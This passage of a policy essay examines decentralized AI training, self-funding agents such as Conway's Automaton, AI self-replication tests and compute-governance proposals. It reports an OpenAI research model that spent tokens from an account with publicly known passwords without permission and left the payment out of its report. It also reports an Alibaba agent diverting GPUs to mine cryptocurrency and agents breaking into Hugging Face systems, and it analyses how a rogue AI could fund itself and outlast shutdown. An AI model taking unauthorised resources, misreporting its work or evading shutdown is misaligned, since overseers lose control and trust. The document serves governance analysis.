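Epoch infers from these cases that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth could continue for three to six years. But at Epoch's own rate of 20 times a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Growth over three to six years would be about 4 times a year, which is slower than the frontier, so the gap would widen. Even if runs grew 20-fold every year until they reached the 50-fold or 5,000-fold limit, they would still be 20 to 160 times smaller than the frontier at that point.

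Epoch also seems to overstate the size of today's largest network. It puts the effective speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data center. According to the settings in Lidin and colleagues' paper, each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens a round. Seventeen participants would process about 200 million tokens in a 21-minute round. By the rule of thumb above, that is about 7 × 10^16 operations a second, or 1/13 of Epoch's figure. Epoch's figure may reflect what the chips could do at full speed. At the lower speed, the data center would be about 4,000 times faster than the network.

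The 2026 runs haven't kept up with the trend either. A decentralized project would have to train a model with about 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year to stay on it. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1. Pluralis's server refused 99.98 percent of requests, mostly because the run was full, but the 3.3 million requests came from only 612 internet addresses. By comparison, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

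Optimists answer that payment will attract far more hardware than volunteering has. Long (2024) made this case for Pluralis in *Decentralized Training Looms*, writing that Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. If a protocol can pay for that much hardware, decentralized training could produce the best models even if it is less efficient.

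Electricity is a misleading measure here, though, because on Epoch's figures mining equipment costs about $2 million per megawatt and an AI data center about $30 million. The money invested in Bitcoin mining would therefore buy about one gigawatt of AI capacity, not 17. Bitcoin miners also earn a coin with a large market, whereas people who train a model can't be paid until it brings in money, unless a token's buyers pay in advance, as Bittensor's did.

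### Four concerns for governments

Kryś and colleagues classify OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as distributed training because one company coordinated it across its own sites. They classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, although Prime Intellect chose its participants. Both kinds of training use the same techniques to reduce communication, but they pose different problems, four of which the paper names.

One issue is the spread of capabilities. If companies stop releasing open-weight models, groups of contributors could train their own. Covenant-72B shows that this can work, but it added little to the capabilities already available in downloadable models. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized projects by the additional risk they create, and say governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier.

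They also worry that no one could shut a model down if a network with no center trained or ran it. The training runs so far did have centers. Pluralis could have stopped its run by switching off the first group of layers, and Covenant's run depended on its validator and on Cloudflare.

The third concern is compute structuring, which means dividing a large training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job and none reports it. This becomes more practical when the parts synchronize less often, and it could also happen in distributed training. Kryś and colleagues think cloud providers could detect it if they shared information, but say that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow.

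Finally, training across many sites is harder to detect than training in one building. This concern also applies mainly to large companies, because only they have enough chips for a frontier model. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce the number a run needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

### Why not build a data center?

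The main reply to these worries is that anyone who could assemble enough chips for a frontier model would put them in a data center. Spreading them over the internet wastes computing and complicates the work, so Epoch expects the leading companies to avoid it. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralized setup. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main decentralized training startups had raised a total of about $145 million, around 0.5% of the price of a gigawatt data center.

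In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, even one spread across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Hiding a frontier run in many small data centers would also require laying fiber-optic cable between them, which is hard to conceal.

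This reply is strong for frontier models and weaker for smaller ones. It assumes one organization with the money and legal right to build, whereas Covenant-72B drew on at least 70 participants who may each have owned only a few servers. It also doesn't cover a government or group that can't buy enough chips openly, although they would still have to persuade many chip owners to contribute. Epoch expects decentralized models to trail the frontier, but not by very far, and concludes that rules enforced through large data centers can't reach models below a certain size. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the 10^26 operations that Sastry and colleagues gave as an example threshold.

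Reinforcement learning could weaken the reply further, because it needs neither a huge data center nor fast links between sites. A group could download a large company's open-weight model and improve it on scattered machines, as Prime Intellect did, without doing a large training run of its own. The AI researcher Ege Erdil told the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning was still poorly understood.

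## Conway's Automaton: AI agents that pay for their own servers

A program can also rent a machine. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program that gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet and has it pay for its own server and language model use. When the money runs out, the program stops. Wen's project, Conway Research, advertises it as the first AI that can earn its own existence without a human. That would make it a self-sovereign agent, one that controls its own money and pays for its own computing, so that no human can stop it by withdrawing either.

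### What the program does

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, so that the model can choose an action, see the result and choose the next one. According to the project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program first creates an Ethereum wallet, uses it to sign in to Conway's services and loads an instruction from the person who launched it. At each turn the model receives that instruction, the history so far and the remaining balance. It can then run commands on a Linux server, put a website online, register a domain name or send a payment.

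The agent's balance determines how it runs. With enough money, it uses a leading model. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops unimportant tasks. Close to zero, it calls the model as rarely as possible while looking for income, and at zero it stops.

An agent with money to spare can copy itself by renting another server, funding a new wallet and writing an instruction for the copy. It can also edit its own code while running. The program logs each change, and whoever launched the agent may inspect the full log.

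The agent can't change one file, which contains three rules that Conway calls a constitution. The rules forbid harming people, limit the agent to honest work, and forbid deception. The ban on harm takes priority over the agent's survival. These rules offer limited protection because the program can stop the model from changing them but can't make the model obey them. Because the code is open source, anyone can also launch a version with different rules.

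### How an agent pays through x402

Automaton buys services through x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for servers that charge money, but hardly anyone used it.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a purchase. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with the 402 code and its payment terms. The agent signs a message authorizing a transfer of stablecoins, usually USDC. A company called a facilitator submits the message to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the server delivers what the agent bought. The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the seller.

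Cards are also too expensive for such small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average x402 payment on Base, a network that Coinbase runs on top of Ethereum, was 5.5 cents. A standard online card fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents would be more than five times the payment.

### Who could still stop an agent

An Automaton agent doesn't need anyone's approval to create a wallet, but it depends on several companies to keep running.

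| What the agent needs | Who controls it | How they could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| USDC | Circle | Freeze the balance at the wallet's address |
| Payments | The facilitator, and Coinbase as operator of Base | Refuse to submit a payment, or delay it |
| A server | Conway | Shut the server down |
| A language model | Conway, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Refuse the agent's requests |
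| A website address | The domain registrar | Suspend the domain |

Conway matters most because it sells both the servers and access to the models. A court order to Conway could reach every agent on its servers at once. A post on the exchange OKX's site, *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, describes the project in its title as an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system".

The agent could replace some of these suppliers. Other companies can run Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Conway offers, and OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency. Someone can also run Automaton's code on their own computer, though they can then switch that computer off. But an agent that loses its server can't look for another one unless a copy is already running elsewhere.

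In the first weeks, Wen also paid some of the bills himself. He bought server credits $1,000 at a time, agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview with him. His bank or card company could therefore have ended part of the experiment by declining a payment.

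### Did 18,000 agents register?

BestHub's *Automaton* reports, without giving a source, that more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch. Wen mentioned only "thousands" that were checking the software site GitHub for new versions.

Part of the claim can be checked because Conway says each agent registers on Base under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 50,985 registrations on Base from all projects up to May 13, 2026, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* Only 26.9 percent, or about 13,700, had a valid file describing the agent. About 7,600 also declared a service that others could use. Even if every valid file belonged to an Automaton agent, there would be fewer than 18,000 such agents.

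The ownership figures also cast doubt on the claim. One percent of wallets owned 54.9 percent of the registrations on Base, leaving about 23,000 for all other wallets. Automaton gives each agent its own wallet, so 18,000 of its agents would account for nearly four-fifths of those.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that structured descriptions could be retrieved for only 72 of the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. This doesn't prove that the reported number of registered Automaton agents is false. "Registered" might mean that an agent signed in to Conway's servers, and a description file could disappear when the server hosting it shuts down. Either way, the number is weak evidence of how many agents kept running. There appears to be no independent count of the Automaton agents that survived, or of what they earned.

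### What agents have earned

Accounts of single agents are the best evidence on earnings, though most come from blogs and nobody has audited them. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, a post by vmxd, describes a project that it doesn't name but whose slogan matches Automaton's. One user ran the project for 14 days, and it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. Many of the goals were to write sales documents for customers who didn't exist. vmxd praises the code but concludes that a wallet only lets a program spend money, and that it needs customers and a reputation to earn any.

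*Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, presents itself as an agent's own account of more than 230 hours on Conway's servers. It reports that the agent had $7.61 of credit left and had launched 371 short-lived worker programs, all of which had stopped. It recommends writing articles for tips but doesn't report how much that brought in.

Similar projects have also lost money. The samiopenlife blog post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* gives its result in the title. Auto Company's *Cycle #96* reports that 14 agents built 25 products but gained no users. The table also includes an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week, the most successful case for which Qu and colleagues cite a dollar amount.

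| Agent | Period | Spent | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one vmxd describes | 14 days | $39.26 on model calls | $0 |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 |
| Auto Company | 96 work cycles | Not comparable | $0 |
| The blog-writing agent | 1 week | Not given | About $200 |

Some agents survive because people keep funding them. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money, while one, called Sami, was still running five months later. If Sami is the agent behind the 79-day account, it had by then spent almost four times its starting money and earned $50, so someone must have added more. According to a Product Hunt post, 13 of the 23 agents in another such project had stopped, including one that cost $11 a day to run. The other ten were still running, though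 not necessarily at a profit.

Wen's explanation for the lack of success stories is that an agent that finds a profitable strategy, for instance on a betting market, has no reason to advertise it. That is possible, and human traders are secretive for the same reason, but nobody can use any hidden successes as evidence.

### How much agents buy from one another

An agent could also earn money by selling services to other agents. To measure this market, Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, then traced where the money came from and where it went.

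About 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of wallets that shared a source of funds or a distinctive address pattern. Some of those may be real sales by a company that manages wallets for its customers. The remaining 15 percent went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify.

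Faking a payment costs the payer almost nothing, since the money comes back and the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. They estimate that genuine independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalog.

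Most sellers earned little. Of the 811 payment addresses behind the catalog's listings on Base, 624 had received at least one payment, and the median lifetime revenue among those 624 was $3.96. The agent that vmxd describes would have spent that much on model calls in a day and a half.

The market was smaller in the summer. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in the 30 days before August 3, 2026, or about $21,000 a day, compared with a daily average of about $158,000 over Ling and colleagues' longer period. The 16,892 buyers spent an average of $38 each. The $639,049 was enough to rent about 378 H100s for the month at $2.35 an hour.

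### Vitalik Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticized the project within days. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, he opposes agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" and thinks Ethereum should provide guardrails for them. An agent that runs unchecked for a week can repeat a mistake for a week. As a guardrail, a smart contract could let the agent spend $20 a day and require a person's signature for anything more. Automaton mainly limits an agent by its balance, so an agent that earns more can do more.

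Nader Dabit, a software developer, answered that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments whose value became clear only later. Wen argues that it's safer to develop such agents in public, where people can watch them, than in private. Bankless takes a middle position and recommends more such experiments in controlled settings.

Wen's answer works better for the code than for the agents. Anyone can read the program, but reading it doesn't reveal what thousands of separate copies are doing, and Wen expects the profitable ones to keep their methods secret. Conway could monitor or shut down the agents on its own servers, which would be a safeguard but would contradict the claim that they need no human operator.

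### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path from an ordinary agent to a self-sovereign one into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools through a person's accounts | Ending the program or canceling its access |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its server or account |
| 3 | Copy itself to new servers | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
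| 4 | Also change its own code and strategy as conditions change | Cooperation among many companies or countries |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue *R* over some period is at least as large as its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

None of the accounts of Automaton shows an agent that meets this condition. Yet the program can already copy itself and edit its code, which are features of Levels 3 and 4. An agent can therefore have the technical abilities of a higher level without the income that is supposed to pay for them.

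The developer may also remain involved. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each copy can pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the last two to appear first because developers profit from them. Investigators could follow payments to a developer, and a developer who holds the key to a shared wallet can empty it.

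Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't make the agent autonomous. A standing order at a bank also pays the rent automatically without being independent. On this view, an agent with a wallet still pursues a person's goal on a company's machine.

The two papers partly agree. Qu and colleagues also treat the server as a weak point, and Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency and call for research into which of these threats are realistic. Qu and colleagues are more confident and describe self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility because wallets, cloud services and self-updating programs already exist.

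Whether existing parts can be combined into a working system depends mainly on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that early mistakes can spread through later work, and that an agent may break things that used to work when it modifies itself. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, the best agents they cite completed 2.5 percent of the projects. At that rate, an agent attempting $200 jobs would earn an average of $5 per attempt, so it would make a profit only if each attempt cost less than that. The result dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

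### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's parameters from where they are stored, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups.

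The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine when the institute counted only the hardest version of each task. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time meets it if attempts are independent (1 − 0.933^10 is about 50 percent). Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

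In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wrote that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. Models could complete simplified versions of some early steps, including the identity checks that financial services require. The institute still thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete many such steps in a row undetected.

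Conway says its customers need no human account, and an Akash renter needs only a wallet, so a model that failed every identity test in RepliBench could still rent a server this way if it had money. A program doesn't need to be very capable to do this. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a research prototype whose copies run on commercial servers paid for in Bitcoin.

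### Two incidents at large companies

On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run it on a test version of Ethereum. This required test tokens, which have almost no cash value. Nobody had given the model any tokens or allowed it to spend them. When it couldn't get free ones, it searched for accounts whose passwords were publicly known, found one that held tokens and used them to pay the fees. This account comes from *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

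The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the passwords were public and the tokens were worthless. Its final report omitted the payment. OpenAI found the payment three months later, on September 25, while auditing old runs. It has since restricted internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

A bank might have asked who was using the account, whereas a blockchain accepts any transfer with a valid signature. The incident was harmless because the sum was small, but the same reasoning could lead a model to use an account that holds much more money.

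The other case involved ROME, an agent that researchers at Alibaba were training to use software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers matched the alerts to moments when the model was running commands, and found that it had diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Their account doesn't establish a motive, although AI Productivity concludes that the model had decided mining was useful to it. There is no sign that the model used the proceeds to keep itself running.

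Alibaba noticed because it owned the machines and was already watching the network. The OpenAI payment went unnoticed for longer, even though it was on a public blockchain, because nobody was looking for it. An agent on a server rented from a stranger might face less monitoring than it would at either company.

### Are wallets and rented GPUs enough for a rogue AI?

Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, has claimed that wallets and permissionless GPU clouds already give a rogue AI everything it needs. A rogue AI here means one that keeps running against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

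He is right that a program can rent a GPU without an identity check. But a rogue AI also needs a model to run on it. If the AI relies on Claude or GPT over the internet, Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse its requests. To avoid that, it needs an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a private one, and neither a wallet nor a GPU market provides the stolen copy.

The table compares monthly costs with two of the earnings figures above. The last three rows use the $2.35 hourly rate for an H100 and cover only the GPUs that hold the model. The Chinese company MiniMax reported the $1 an hour figure for one of its own models in certain configurations.

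| What the agent runs on | Cost for 30 days | Share covered at $200 a week | Share covered at $50 in 79 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional calls to an outside model, as in vmxd | $84 | 1,019% | 23% |
| A cheap model running constantly at $1 an hour | $720 | 119% | 2.6% |
| Its own 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 | $1,692 | 51% | 1.1% |
| Its own 671-billion-parameter model on five H100s | $8,460 | 10% | 0.2% |
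| Its own 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 18 H100s | $30,456 | 3% | 0.1% |

The highest of these earnings would pay for an agent that uses someone else's model, but wouldn't cover one H100. The blog-writing agent also earned its $200 through a publishing platform, which could have closed its account.

The strongest point in Qureshi's favor is that a rogue AI wouldn't have to earn its money honestly. Grigera Naón recalls that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords and security flaws to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent with those skills might find it easier to steal cryptocurrency than to attract customers. A theft of $1 million would pay for the 18 H100s for almost three years. If the money were in USDC, Circle could freeze it, but nobody could freeze bitcoin.

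The supply of GPUs would still limit the number of copies. Running 1,000 copies of the 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 H100s, about 15 times as many GPUs as Akash had available in early 2026, and would cost $8.46 million a month. Vast.ai may have enough GPUs, but it requires an account. However, a single copy can serve many agents at once, so a small group of agents could run on a handful of GPUs.

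It would also have to replace the copies that others shut down. Qu and colleagues express this as a race in which new copies must appear faster than old ones disappear. If *C* is what a copy costs to run each month, *K* the cost of launching a new one and *T* the number of months a copy lasts on average, then a group of copies that lives on its own earnings persists only if

(*R* − *C*) / *K* > 1 / *T*

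where *R* is now the monthly revenue of each copy. Suppose a copy runs on one H100, lasts a month before someone shuts it down, and needs a month's rent to get started. It would have to earn more than $3,384 a month, about four times as much as the blog-writing agent's best week would bring in if it continued. A person who kept adding money would remove this requirement, but the agent would then depend on that person, and investigators might be able to trace the payments.

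## Customer checks for computing and identities for agents: the proposals and the dispute

An Akash provider sees only the blockchain address of whoever rents its GPU, and Conway rents servers to programs that have no human account. Some proposals would make sellers of computing identify their customers, as banks do. Others would give AI agents lasting identities that sellers could look up. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on customer checks for cloud providers, but it has not put the rule into force.

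### The Commerce Department's proposal

The proposed rule began as a measure against foreign hackers, who rent American servers, carry out an attack, and move to new servers before investigators can identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two requirements.

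The rule would cover infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computers on which customers can run software of their choice. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. The rule defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers such a service, a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country. The definition has no minimum size and counts free trials.

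Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's legal name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. It would also record the IP addresses the customer used to access the service. If the customer were a company, the provider would have to identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider could check these details against documents or in other ways, and would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed.

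American customers would be exempt, but providers would have to ask every new customer some questions to establish who was American. A provider's written program would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close an account if the provider couldn't form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Foreign companies that resell an American provider's service would have to run the same checks.

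Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The text includes no computing threshold for a large model, but the department would publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a foreign country where many attacks originate.

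Public comments closed on April 29, 2024. Providers would have had a year to comply after a final rule, according to Mondaq, but the department had not issued one when AGORA collected the text in March 2025. By then the proposal had lost part of its legal basis, because the training reports and reseller duties rested on Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The 2021 order remains, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency. The department could therefore still finalize the identity checks.

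Biden's order only told the department to propose rules for customer checks in computing, and no provider has yet had to follow them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore overstates the order's effect when it calls the order a working precedent for such checks.

### Which suppliers the rule would cover

Vast.ai fits the definition of a provider, since it is a Delaware company and all its renters have accounts. The hosts, who own the machines, are harder to classify. The definition covers a host in Ohio as a United States person who offers computing, but the renter's account is with Vast.ai, and the host may never learn the renter's name. The definitions don't mention marketplaces, and the most practical reading is that Vast.ai would do the checks for all its hosts. For a host in Warsaw, coverage depends on whether the department regards a Polish owner's machine in Poland as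 part of Vast.ai's American service.

An Akash provider in Ohio also fits the definition. The rule applies to accounts, which it defines as formal business relationships with recorded transactions, and a lease on a blockchain arguably qualifies. The provider would then need the name and street address of a customer it knows only by a wallet address, although its software usually bids within two minutes. American providers would have to add an identity check or stop bidding. Providers abroad who own their machines would mostly fall outside the rule. Overclock Labs, the American company that developed Akash, would be a more obvious target because its Console website already has accounts for customers who pay by card.

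Under the rule, a customer must be an individual or an organization, so there is no category for an AI agent that rents a server for itself. A provider that followed the rule would have to identify the person behind the agent's wallet or refuse to serve the agent.

Contributors to a decentralized training run probably aren't providers, because they run the project's software on their own machines and don't rent them to a customer who can install anything. Many would be customers, though, so a foreign contributor to Covenant-72B who rented eight GPUs from an American cloud would have had to identify themselves. But the cloud would have had little chance of recognizing the whole run from one participant's share.

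### The Remote Access Security Act and other laws

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can still rent them through cloud services. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, doesn't regard cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate them.

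The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the previous month, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins reports that the House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its case for the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

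Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses and impose penalties, including on those who provide the access. The bill doesn't require identity checks, but it would give sellers a reason to do them, because its definition of remote access includes negligent access, and a seller who never asked who was renting a controlled chip might have trouble defending itself.

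The bill's reach depends on the chip, not the seller's nationality. American export law still applies to many American products abroad, so a provider in Warsaw with an H100 could need a license to rent it to a Chinese customer. The bill wouldn't affect American renters, and a host whose graphics card isn't subject to export controls wouldn't need a license.

Other laws place duties on model developers. The EU's AI Act requires extra safety work for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that none of these governments has an independent way to verify the computing figures developers report.

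| Measure | Vast.ai host | Akash provider | Contributor to a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal (not final) | Probably through Vast.ai's own checks | American providers; mostly not those abroad | Only as a foreign customer of an American cloud |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House) | If the chip is controlled and the renter foreign | The same, including many providers abroad | Unclear, if a foreign organizer controls the work |
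| EU AI Act and SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No; the organizer, above the threshold |

### The safety case for customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two researchers on computing and AI policy, proposed in 2023 that cloud providers check customers who use very large amounts of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code. According to the paper, such checks cover a company's owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work.

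An exported chip is hard to recover, but a cloud provider can cut off access to a rented one the same day. The provider also learns about a large project while it is still running. An essay in Asterisk adds that checks at data centers could at least establish that a customer is not a criminal organization or a hostile state. These checks could begin immediately. The essay also favors more ambitious steps, such as registering large training runs in advance, but those depend on technical methods that researchers have yet to work out.

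A rough calculation shows whom the warnings would catch. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching California's threshold takes

10^26 / (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

at full speed, and more in practice. Someone who rented all 334 GPUs that Akash offered in early 2026 would need almost a year to trigger a warning set at a tenth of the threshold, even if every GPU were an H100. An agent that ran a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 18 H100s would use about 13,000 chip-hours a month, or a twentieth of 1 percent of the threshold. The scheme suits the purpose for which Egan and Heim designed it, which is to notice someone training a frontier model. It would not notice a rogue agent running a model that already exists.

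Providers could also try to detect AI training from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Classifiers that use such signals have identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

The main weakness of checks that each company makes alone is that customers can divide their work between providers. Heim and Konstantin Pilz suggested to Transformer that a government program could let cloud providers share information, so that they could detect when several moderate customers were really one large customer.

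### Cost, privacy and where customers would go

Most companies and groups that commented on an early version of the Commerce rule worried about cost. They reported that cloud providers usually ask for little more than an email address and a payment method. Large clouds can spread the cost of identity checks over many customers, but small sellers can't. In the first quarter of 2026, Akash's 58 active providers earned an average of about $4,400 each, which wouldn't pay for a compliance program. The department tried to address this objection by letting programs vary with a provider's size and risk. It would also exempt companies that run an approved system for preventing abuse, though not from reporting large training runs.

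The privacy objection is to the records that providers would have to keep. If a foreign student rented one GPU for an afternoon, the provider would hold the student's name, address and a log of each connection for at least two years. Some commenters asked how this would fit with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with other legal obligations. The rule would also require providers to protect the records from employees who don't need to see them. Collecting the records creates a risk of leaks, which these safeguards would reduce but not eliminate.

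Other commenters expected determined attackers to get past the checks, and warned that foreign customers would move to companies outside the United States. American investigators would then lose the records they can obtain now. A customer's options depend on how much computing they need. A developer who wants 20,000 linked GPUs has few alternatives to the large clouds, while someone who needs 18 GPUs has many, including markets that do not identify their customers.

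Customer checks could also give more power to the few companies able to carry them out. Kryś and colleagues cite the argument that depending on a small number of AI providers could leave people and nations without economic or political influence, and that cheap, collectively owned models could remedy this. The Commerce proposal would give some of that power to the government, since one official could cut off a whole country's customers after consulting other departments.

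These objections are stronger against the Commerce rule than against Egan and Heim's scheme. The Commerce rule would check foreign customers of every size because its original target was hackers, who need little computing. Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt students, small companies and nearly everyone on Akash, so it would also do little about the users of peer-to-peer markets who worry people most.

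### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach because he thinks it would require total control over distributed computing. The same GPU can render a film, simulate the weather or train a language model, so a government couldn't tell from the hardware alone which machines it would need to control.

Power readings give some support to his view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate models or financial calculations, and reports that no published study measures how often such a test would be wrong.

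The usual answer is that compute governance depends on quantity. Weather forecasters and film studios use GPUs too, but a regulator can find out who has tens of thousands of the best chips without inspecting everyone's computer. Heim and Pilz count only about a dozen companies with enough data center capacity for a frontier model. If one of them turns out to be simulating the weather, the regulator has made an unnecessary inspection, but it still hasn't needed to control the internet.

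This answers Mueller if the aim is to watch frontier training, but not if the aim is to stop anyone from running a dangerous model that is already public. A rule that reached every machine able to run such a model would affect universities, hospitals, game studios and people at home, and would come close to the total control that Mueller describes.

### Rahman's countermeasures

Decentralized training could weaken the argument from quantity if developers no longer needed large sites. A simulation in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that training spread over many small sites could exceed every computing threshold in existing and proposed rules, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and recommends several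 countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Rated effect on private groups | Rated effect on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Owners report chips they buy, sell or scrap, and the chips prove roughly where they are | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Staff who report an illegal run receive part of the penalty | High | Low |
| Registration by memory | Clusters with a lot of memory must register, even if they are slow | Medium | Medium |
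| Short-notice inspections | Inspectors visit suspected sites | Medium | Medium |

In the location check, a server at a known place sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Most chips now in use lack the necessary features, so the method would take years to become useful.

Whistleblowing needs no new hardware, and a scattered operation has more potential informants because hundreds of sites need people to buy, install and repair the machines. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls.

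Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as an extreme burden on everyone else, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic because most of it is encrypted.
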